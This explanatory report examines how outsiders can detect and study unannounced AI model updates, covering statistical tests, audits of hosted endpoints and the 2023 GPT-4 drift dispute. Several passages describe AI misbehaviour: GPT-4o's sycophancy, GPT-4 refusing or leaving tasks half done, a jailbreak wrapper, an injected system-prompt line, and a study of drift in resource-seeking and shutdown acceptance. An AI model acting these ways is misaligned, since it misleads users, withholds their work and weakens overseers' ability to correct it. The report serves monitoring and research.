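# Unannounced AI model updates and withdrawals as natural experiments

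## What is an unannounced model update, and when can it serve as an experiment?

An unannounced model update is a change that an AI provider makes to the system behind a product without telling the people who rely on it. A provider is a company that trains and serves a model, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude). Many of its customers are deployers, who are people or organizations that build the model into a product or their own work. Deployers send text to the provider's servers and get text back, but they see very little of what happens in between.

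Suppose a firm that sells kitchen equipment uses an AI assistant to answer customer complaints. On Friday the assistant refuses refund requests that arrive after the thirty-day limit, and on Monday it grants them. Nobody at the firm has changed the assistant's instructions, the complaints are about the same products, and the invoice lists the same model. The most obvious explanation is that the model changed, which may be right, but the provider could have changed several other things over the weekend. The firm could also have changed something without anyone thinking of it as a change to the assistant. For example, the legal department may have rewritten the returns page that the assistant looks up.

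If the provider did replace the model over the weekend while the firm's users, tasks and instructions stayed the same, a researcher can compare Friday with Monday as a rough experiment on whether the model or its surroundings produced the behavior. How rough the experiment is depends on what the provider changed and what else changed at the same time.

### The layers a provider can change

A deployed AI system has several layers, and the provider can alter any of these:

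- The weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. Providers usually revise them through post-training, the stage after the first large training run that shapes how the model answers and behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model GPT-4o went through five major updates in ChatGPT in its first year, each with new post-training.
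- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages. Deployers write their own, and providers write them for their own apps. In April 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts, the company added a line capping the length of answers to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. It took the line out four days later because, together with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse.
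- The harness, meaning the software around the model that handles its tools, memory, settings and conversation history. That March Anthropic had lowered a harness setting in Claude Code, the default for how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. It went back on this in April after users complained.
- The router, which sends each request to a particular model or machine. In August and September 2025 some Claude requests went to the wrong servers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, put the share at up to 16% of requests.
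- The serving software, which turns the weights into an answer on actual hardware. It includes safety classifiers, which screen for harmful content, and sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. The 2025 episode involved faults here too: InfoQ (2025) described bugs in compilation pipelines, on a service that Anthropic runs across three hardware platforms. OpenAI's *Changelog* has a more recent case. On September 25, 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read pictures. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

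Strictly speaking, only a change of weights is a model swap. A routing change counts as a swap for a customer if it sends their requests to a different model, even though nobody retrained anything, but not if it sends them to a different machine running the same weights.

The deployment context is everything outside the weights: the system prompt, harness, serving software, users, their tasks and the deployer's goals. The provider controls much of this context, so it can change something without changing the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a developer documentation page, says that the company fixes the weights for each model ID but continues to change the infrastructure around them. It names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a previously stable ID starts to behave differently. Outsiders have to trust the company's claim that the weights stay fixed.

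They can seldom work out the layer themselves. Chishti and colleagues, software researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU, tested Claude models through the ordinary web interface.

One database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for Chishti and colleagues passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a silent infrastructure change, but also listed new weights, revised safety policies and randomness as possible causes of such shifts. Randomness is hard to rule out with only three to five runs per prompt.

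### Names that stay fixed and names that move

A deployer who wants to know whether the weights changed can start with the model's name. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases switch to the latest stable Gemini model as soon as it is available. The alias described in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production work.

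A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. Product names are even less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.5 Instant got a new response style in May 2026, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers, but kept its name.

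Providers eventually withdraw snapshots too. Deprecation is notice that the provider will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", commits on its deprecations page to at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. A retirement is announced, but a deployer who moves to the recommended replacement ends up with a different model, just as after an update.

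Announcements also vary in timing and detail. In August 2024 OpenAI posted that a new GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT "since last week", and Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the company declined to say how it differed from the old one. OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little.

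In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) point to the difficulty of testing as a reason providers don't announce updates. To tell users what has changed, a developer would need to run benchmarks across all the uses people have found for the model, many of which the developer never anticipated. This explains thin release notes better than it explains silence, because a provider can announce that a model has changed without knowing how.

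### Experiments that nobody arranged

Public health researchers have long used natural experiments. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which updates the UK Medical Research Council's guidance, defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to it. The groups can differ by place, time, or a characteristic such as age. One of the paper's examples is the school leaving age. Governments raised it for educational reasons, and researchers could later compare the adult health of people who reached that age before and after the change.

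Some methodologists want a narrower definition of a natural experiment, under which the event must assign people as if at random. Craig and colleagues don't require this. They argue that "as-if random" is hard to define and that researchers can check it only on the characteristics they have measured. They treat it as one end of a spectrum. The broader definition suits model updates, few of which assign users at random. Craig and colleagues list phased rollouts and errors in delivery among the opportunities for research, and both occur with AI providers.

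Any such study is difficult because nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the change. If someone takes a tablet for a headache and the headache is gone an hour later, the tablet may have worked, or the headache may have passed by then anyway. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from other evidence.

The simplest stand-in is the past. A household that fits a new boiler can compare this winter's gas bill with last winter's, and this before-and-after comparison works if the two winters were equally cold. Likewise, Friday's answers are a fair baseline for Monday's if the complaints were alike. Measuring the same people twice is safer than sampling whoever turns up, which is mostly what a firm's chat logs record, because a change in who is measured can be mistaken for a different outcome.

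A comparison group helps separate the effect of a change from the effects of other events at the same time, such as a cold winter. When Scotland introduced free dental check-ups, one evaluation used the rest of the UK, where the policy did not apply, to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without it. For a model update, the comparison group might be customers who use the model through an interface that the update did not reach. The difference-in-differences is the change in outcomes among affected customers minus the change in the comparison group.

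Reversal means undoing a change to see whether the old behavior returns. If a car starts to whistle on the motorway after its owner fits a roof rack, and stops when the owner takes the rack off, that is good evidence that the rack caused the noise, unless the wind dropped on the same day. AI models allow unusually clean reversals because a provider can restore exactly the same weights, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April 2025 update within days.

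### Model, context, or both

Suppose the kitchen firm establishes that the weights did change over the weekend. There are still three possible explanations. The first is that the model is at fault. Post-training may have made it more eager to please users, so that it would give in to insistent customers in any deployment. The second is that the deployment context is at fault. The rewritten returns page may have caused the problem, in which case the old model would have granted Monday's refunds too. The third is that the problem requires both the new model and something in its context. For example, the firm's system prompt has always said that customers should leave satisfied. That line may have had little effect on the old model's replies, while the new model follows it literally. Neither the line nor the new model would cause the problem alone. An effect that appears only when a certain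 model is combined with a certain context is called an interaction.

The effect of a model update may well depend on the harness, meaning the instructions and software around the model. Anthropic adjusts the Claude Code harness before each model release because, in its experience, every model behaves slightly differently. A deployer who changes nothing when the model changes may be running the new model on instructions tuned to the old one.

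The three explanations predict different things about what would happen if someone varied the model and the setting separately:

| Where the fault lies | Another model, same setting | Same model, another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Problem disappears | Problem remains |
| Deployment context | Problem remains | Problem disappears |
| Combination of the two | Problem disappears | Problem disappears |

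An unplanned model swap supplies only the middle column of the table. If the problem appears or disappears when the model changes, the context alone cannot explain it, but the swap can't distinguish a faulty model from a bad match between model and context. Telling them apart requires testing the same model in another context, which an update alone doesn't provide. If the problem persists after the swap, the context is more likely to be the cause, but this evidence is weaker than the table suggests because successive models from one provider share much of their training and may share the fault.

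Even clear evidence that the model is at fault doesn't explain how it came to be that way. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with a small number of users looked good. The fault was in the model's weights, but part of its cause was organizational, since OpenAI's measures of success had helped to shape the model and then helped to get it released.

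### What makes a model change a good experiment

A model change is most informative when researchers know its date, nothing else changed, users and tasks stayed the same, and the old version is still available. Real cases rarely meet all four conditions.

Researchers need to know the date of an update to separate the answers given before it from those given after. If an update is disclosed a week late, they can't be sure which model produced the answers logged that week. A gradual rollout makes even an announced date imprecise, because some users have the new model while others still have the old one. If researchers can tell which users had which model, though, they can use the users still on the old one as a comparison group. A known date also lets researchers run what Craig and colleagues call a placebo test, which repeats the comparison around a day when nothing happened. If the answers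 shift just as much around that day, the shift at the update is weak evidence that the update caused it.

Companies often make several changes at once. Anthropic added the length limit to Claude Code's system prompt on the day it released the model Opus 4.7, so users who switched models that day got both changes. OpenAI often builds a GPT-4o update by combining many separately tested adjustments to training. These adjustments all end up in the weights, so they count as one change when the question is whether the model or its context was at fault. The update is almost no help, however, in finding which adjustment did the damage.

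Users also change their behavior after an update. Some leave when an assistant's manner changes, others learn to phrase their requests differently, and the kitchen firm's customers may tell each other that refunds have become easy to get. Within a few weeks the firm is receiving different complaints, so the first days after a change are the most useful to study. A researcher can keep the tasks constant by sending a fixed set of prompts, but the results will then apply to those prompts and less to the firm's customers.

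While the old version is still available, researchers can ask it new questions instead of relying on whatever somebody happened to log. Retirements have exact dates, but they remove the model needed for comparison. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring them. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11. Anyone who needs that model's answers for a comparison has to record them before then, unless they arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

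## How can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

The first sign of a change usually comes from users. Someone posts that the assistant has become terse or bad at code, and others reply that they have noticed it too. These posts are free, early and sometimes right, but users also miss real changes and report changes that never happened.

### Complaints as evidence

Late in 2023, many users complained that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had become "lazy". It refused tasks or left them half done, especially when users asked for code. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied through ChatGPT's account on X that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th". The company said the behavior was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix.

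When users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, OpenAI accepted that there might be a real fault, even though it had not released a new model. In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, the company said it did not think the model had "somehow changed itself" since November, but that a fault might affect only some prompts, and customers and employees might take a long time to notice it. The complaints had been going on for months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished. The next month, the company's chief executive said ChatGPT should now be less lazy, as Nagpaul reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024).

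The users were probably right about the behavior, since OpenAI released a fix for it. But the timing of their complaints was poor evidence of when it began. Complaints surged in December, but according to OpenAI there was no update that month.

Some users suspected that the model had learned from human writing to slow down before the holidays. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a test of this idea by Rob Lynch, who gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt that set the month as May and 477 times with one that set it as December. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average, a difference far too large to be due to chance. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported the researcher Ian Arawjo's objection that Lynch's t-test assumes a normal distribution, which answer lengths do not follow. This matters less with 477 answers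 for each month, because averages over samples that large are close to normally distributed. The bigger limitations are that Lynch used only one task and that an answer 5% shorter is very different from unfinished code. Still, if a model does respond to the date, a service that puts the current date in its system prompt can change its behavior from month to month without any update.

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice when a model is swapped. They asked 252 online participants to run eight searches each of a database of American Civil War portraits, looking for matches to a photo. For each search, the software randomly picked one of two face-recognition models, from 2017 and 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. Although the older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20, participants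 were right in only 48.87% of 1,764 judgments, about the rate expected from guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not, so their reports were not evidence that a change had happened.

The same participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 for the older one on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which was which. Averaged ratings can therefore reveal a difference that individuals can't identify when asked. In a second study, ten regular users of a real photo-identification site knew that it had added a new model and could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. Seven mostly preferred the new one, but they formed conflicting theories about how it worked, and some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

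People who use one chatbot every day have more evidence to judge by than these face-search participants did, but for both groups a change in the model is hard to separate from a change in the task. Nearly every face search used a different photo, just as nearly every chatbot conversation is about something new.

### A test for change

A statistical test gets around this by keeping the tasks the same. An outsider can run one in five steps:

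1. Choose a set of prompts and fix everything else that is under the tester's control: the model name, the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature, which is the setting for how much randomness goes into each answer.
2. Send each prompt several times and store the answers.
3. After the suspected change, do exactly the same again.
4. Compute a distance between the old set of answers and the new one.
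5. Compare that distance with the distances that turn up when nothing has changed.

People tend to skip the last step, but the others show little without it. An unchanged model's answers can vary because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, regrouped the requests to an unchanged model and found that 11–21% of its answers in open-ended chat changed in substance. If a firm sends a hundred such prompts on Friday and again on Monday, and fifteen answers differ in substance, an unchanged model could have produced that result.

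Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a test that follows these steps. Its distance, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, rests on a simple measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token (a token is a word or piece of a word). If S stands for the average similarity of a pair of answers, the distance is

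D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

Suppose two of Friday's answers to a customer's complaint match at 40 positions on average, two of Monday's also match at 40, and a Friday answer and a Monday answer match at 34. Then D is 40 + 40 − 2 × 34, or 12. If the model were the same on both days, mixed pairs would match at about as many positions as same-day pairs, and D would be close to zero.

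Whether 12 is large depends on how much the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The tester pools all the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes D, and repeats this about a thousand times. The random groups differ only by chance, so these values show how large D can get without a change in the model. If fewer than 5% of them reach 12, the test reports a change. This threshold gives the test a false alarm rate of about 5%.

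Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, storing the weights at lower precision to reduce running costs, and watermarked others, nudging the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected the mildest alteration, a cut from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, much less often. It always detected the replacement of one model by another, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four for some pairs. It also detected light extra training on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia snippets. This is useful because outsiders seldom know which topics an update was supposed to affect.

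They then audited 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model. Nine companies were selling access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and Meta publishes the weights of those models, so the researchers could compare each service with the original. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that did not match, and the dearest audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimizations that alter the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares the interest.)

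A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since larger distances on coding problems were only moderately correlated with larger gaps in accuracy. The audit also depended on published weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT or Claude. For those models, testers can only compare current answers with ones that somebody collected before the change.

### How many trials it takes

Many deployers care less about the wording of answers than about how often the assistant does one particular wrong thing. Suppose that the kitchen firm's assistant used to grant 10% of late refund requests against the rules, and that the new version grants 20%. The number of trials the firm needs with each version is roughly

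n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to accepting a false alarm 5% of the time, and the 0.84 to catching a real change 80% of the time. Putting in 0.10 and 0.20 gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials per version. With only 20 trials per version, the firm would expect two wrong refunds before the change and four after, a difference that often arises by chance.

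The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so small changes are expensive to detect:

| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | about 4,050 |

The last row's example comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) and shows the kind of change reported in studies of harmful behavior. Severe misbehavior is the hardest kind to track over time because it is usually rare.

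The trials have to be independent, so six rewordings of one complaint don't count as six trials. Extra tests of the new version can only partly make up for a shortage of old answers. With fewer than about 70 answers from the old version, the firm in this example can't reach 80% power however often it tests the new one. A firm that wants to detect changes therefore has to record answers before anything seems wrong.

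A monitor that tests a model every day at the 5% significance level will raise about 18 false alarms a year if the model never changes. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter, so it needs more data.

### Measuring style and disposition

Simple features of the text can also reveal a change. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They compared the distributions of features such as length and emotional tone using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Word count was the most sensitive single feature they tried.

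Their hardest trial simulated an update arriving while the tester is still collecting answers. They mixed text from two models and measured how small a difference in the mixture the test could detect. Using word count, with 11,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a difference of three percentage points 97% of the time but never detected two. With 22,000, it detected two points 84% of the time but never one. An outsider with a few hundred answers will therefore probably miss a gradual rollout while the provider is sending the new model only a few percent of requests.

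To check for false alarms, Dima and colleagues split each model's text in half and compared the halves. None of the five comparisons gave an alarm. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give no alarms in five such comparisons about 77% of the time.

Kaplan's method, from October 2026, measures what the model is inclined to do. Its questions test, for example, whether the model would take resources that its task doesn't need, whether it accepts being shut down, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Each of the first two topics has 30 questions in six wordings, and a second model classifies the answers. Following laboratory practice, Kaplan checked the instrument against itself by having every version of a model answer everything twice. Since the true difference between the two rounds is zero, any apparent difference is noise. At the 5% significance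 level, about two false alarms would be expected for each topic over 40 versions. The self-interest questions gave two, the shutdown questions one, and the harmful requests none.

The smallest drift that such a design can catch 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the refund example). This was about 3 percentage points on self-interest for a model that nearly always gave the good answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier.

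The instrument can also miss a change that appears only at a reasoning setting the outsider didn't test, and providers do change those settings. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the score was 30 points worse. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in two small models, so it is unknown how often provider updates go undetected this way.

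### A daily record from the 2024 election

Very few people were collecting models' answers before they had a reason to. One exception is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put a fixed survey of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and tracked how far each day's answers were from that model's average. This distance should fluctuate around one level while the model stays the same and shift to a new level when it is updated.

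The researchers found steps on three dates. The one on October 2, in GPT-4o, has a good explanation, since OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4o from the May snapshot to the August one between October 2 and 3. This is about as clean a confirmation as an outsider can get, because the researchers were using that alias, OpenAI's records date the move, and none of the other models showed a step that day.

The step on September 3 is harder to explain. It appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It showed up in answers to questions about predictions and exit polls, but hardly at all in answers about the election process. None of the models in this comparison could search the web, so the news could not have caused it. The change was small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from saying that it was not possible to predict the vote to apologizing first and then saying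 much the same. Cen and colleagues could not match this step, or the one on September 24, to any known update.

Two competitors are unlikely to update several models on the same day with similar effects. A more natural explanation is a shared cause, such as a change in the software that sent the models their questions. According to a footnote in the paper, the study's Perplexity model also changed on September 3, to a version with a larger context window. If someone edited the querying software that day, the edit might have altered the other models' prompts or settings too. The paper doesn't suggest this explanation, which would also have to account for Gemini, whose answers fluctuated so much that a small shift might not have been visible. Following several providers at once is still useful, because a researcher who had tracked only Claude would probably have reported an unannounced update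 by Anthropic.

### Do dated names stay fixed?

The researchers had queried Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a dated name, which Anthropic promises will always refer to the same weights. Many deployers rely on such promises to avoid unexpected changes, because they know that an alias can be redirected to a different model. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

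A dated model name can be redirected to a different model. In May 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 05-06 and redirected the name of an earlier preview, 03-25, to it. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by arnaudsm, one participant quoted the announcement as saying that 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Google had therefore disclosed the change, but software that called the old name would have kept running without an error while getting its answers from the new model.

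The redirect did not apply everywhere. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), one developer checked the modelVersion field that Google's interface returns with each answer and found that it still showed the old name for the free, experimental version of 03-25. Google soon paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand, which also removed the experimental version. H_Express, a developer on the forum, complained that Google had still not said whether dated names were permanent. According to a reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, the old model remained available through Vertex, Google's interface for business customers. According to a reply in a later thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, 05-06 had also been redirected, to the plain name gemini-2.5-pro.

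All of these details except the announcement come from developers' posts, and the model names included "preview" or "experimental", labels that warn customers to expect changes. Still, a date in a name is only as reliable as the provider's stated policy for that kind of name. A deployer can easily log the version field with every answer, but that field is also the provider's own claim.

### A detected change can come from any layer

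A test on stored answers can give the approximate date of a change and some idea of its size, but it can't show whether the provider changed the weights. Dima and colleagues demonstrated this incidentally in an experiment on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a model's input. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then kept the weights the same but added a line to the system prompt that called the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told it to ignore this description. The reviews looked normal to a reader, but their average sentiment fell, and the test detected the difference with near certainty. Another line, about the brightest and happiest model, also lowered the sentiment.

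Even a change of hardware can look like model drift. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different rented servers, its score varied by up to about 3 percentage points, as much as the smallest drift the instrument could detect under the best conditions. The baseline should therefore cover several ordinary days to capture this variation, because two samples from one afternoon will make the service look steadier than it is.

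A good test rules out ordinary randomness as the explanation for a difference in a model's outputs. Outsiders need further comparisons or information from the provider to tell whether the cause was new weights, a revised safety policy, or a change in the serving system.

### What providers disclose

Besides providing version fields and deprecation notices, providers sometimes announce when an alias will switch to a new version. In January 2024, OpenAI told customers using the unpinned name gpt-3.5-turbo that it would move them to a new version two weeks after that version launched. But according to Chishti and colleagues, providers rarely say which existing behaviors have become worse, or publish version information that a customer's software could check automatically.

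Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted, requires a provider to tell customers each time it changes the weights behind a model name. The EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the developers it covers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A small update to a model's tone, of the kind that sets off complaints, may not count as a substantial modification.

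Some rules rely on providers to declare changes in advance. Usama and Qadir explain that the AI Act lets a system that keeps learning skip a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) if the first assessment already covered the change. That rule applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device makers specify future modifications.

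Declarations like these are useful only if developers can predict what an update will change, and Usama and Qadir found that they often can't. They trained open models further for a narrow stated purpose, such as better answers to medical questions, and counted the multiple-choice decisions that changed. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the stated purpose. In one case, training on medicine changed 9.9% of a model's decisions on other subjects, while its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points. A release note announcing better medical answers would have been true, and an accuracy benchmark would have shown nothing wrong, but customers with no interest in medicine would still have received a noticeably different model.

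## Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early summer many regular users were convinced it had gotten worse. Some believed a rumor, which OpenAI denied, that the company had degraded the model to save on computing costs. Willison (2023) was among the skeptics and thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

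OpenAI had changed the model and announced the change. According to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), on June 13 it introduced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training in calling functions, or returning structured text that a developer's software can act on. Two weeks later it pointed the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo at the new versions. The announcement described new skills and lower prices, but not what customers might lose. On July 20, with a critical study already in the news, OpenAI added that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse.

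### Two snapshots, the same questions

In that study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered both snapshots of each model, so the researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, could put identical prompts to the old and new versions. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low. The first version of the paper covered four tasks and the final one, from October 2023, covers eight. These are the final figures for four of them:

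| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Code: passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On the two mathematical tasks, GPT-4's accuracy fell while GPT-3.5's rose, so the June update didn't make both models worse at mathematics. GPT-4's answers also got shorter. On the prime number questions, their average length fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]".

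Some of the other changes may have been deliberate. The models were not supposed to answer the 100 sensitive questions, so a drop from 21% to 5% in the share answered is an improvement by that standard. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a popular jailbreak, a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. It also nearly stopped giving opinions, answering 97.6% of 1,506 opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. This would have been a serious decline for someone using GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents, though other users might have welcomed it. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

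The opinion poll included one of the paper's few checks for random variation between runs. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed, but repeating the poll on the same snapshot changed 2.8% of them for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### Five hundred primes

The result that made headlines came from the first version of the paper. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June. Because all 500 numbers were prime, a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no", without doing any mathematics, so the drop alone didn't show that GPT-4 had lost a skill.

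The primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which left out composites (whole numbers divisible by something other than one and themselves) because it studied how a model defends a wrong answer. A model that wrongly denies that a number is prime usually offers a false factorization, which is easy to check. The set suited that purpose, but it was a poor test of whether a model can tell primes from composites.

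In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same snapshots on 500 composites, which the earlier test had lacked. The March GPT-4 almost always classified these as prime too, while the June version almost always classified them as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction, from composite to prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and were mostly guessing, and that the update had changed which answer they usually guessed. The models often listed the divisors to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

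Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure fits the guessing account well, since the model now called almost every number composite and half of them were. The March figure seems not to fit, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%.

Most of the disagreement comes from how each side chose its composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30, so that no model could succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit, so the random set was mostly easy. Only about one in twenty has no factor below 30, so the set contained few numbers like those Narayanan and Kapoor used.

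A very crude rule would be to call a number composite if it ends in 5 or an even digit, and prime otherwise. On the revised test, this rule would get all the primes and about two-thirds of the composites right, for a total of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's score in March. The rule would get all of the critics' composites wrong, and GPT-4 got nearly all of them wrong.

The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule. In some of its March answers, GPT-4 works through the possible divisors one at a time and writes out the quotients, with an occasional slip. Chen and colleagues read eight of these answers closely and judged the logic mostly sound. But in one of the cases they print, GPT-4 wrongly gets a remainder when dividing 4323 by 3, and so misses an easy composite. Because a last-digit rule scores 84% on this test, the test can't show that GPT-4 was doing more than following one.

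So both sets of results can be right. GPT-4's accuracy fell on a balanced set of ordinary numbers, and anyone sending it such numbers with that prompt would have received far more wrong answers in June than in March. But the critics were right that this was weak evidence of a lost skill, because there is little sign that the March version could recognize a composite number without an obvious factor.

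### Capability and behavior

The critique rests on a distinction between capability and behavior. A capability is something that a model can do, and its behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, models acquire capabilities in the first, very expensive stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows mainly shapes behavior, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. On this view the June update should have left GPT-4's capabilities much as they were, even if its behavior changed a great deal. (The division was neater in 2023 than it is now, because companies have since used post-training to teach models to reason at length.)

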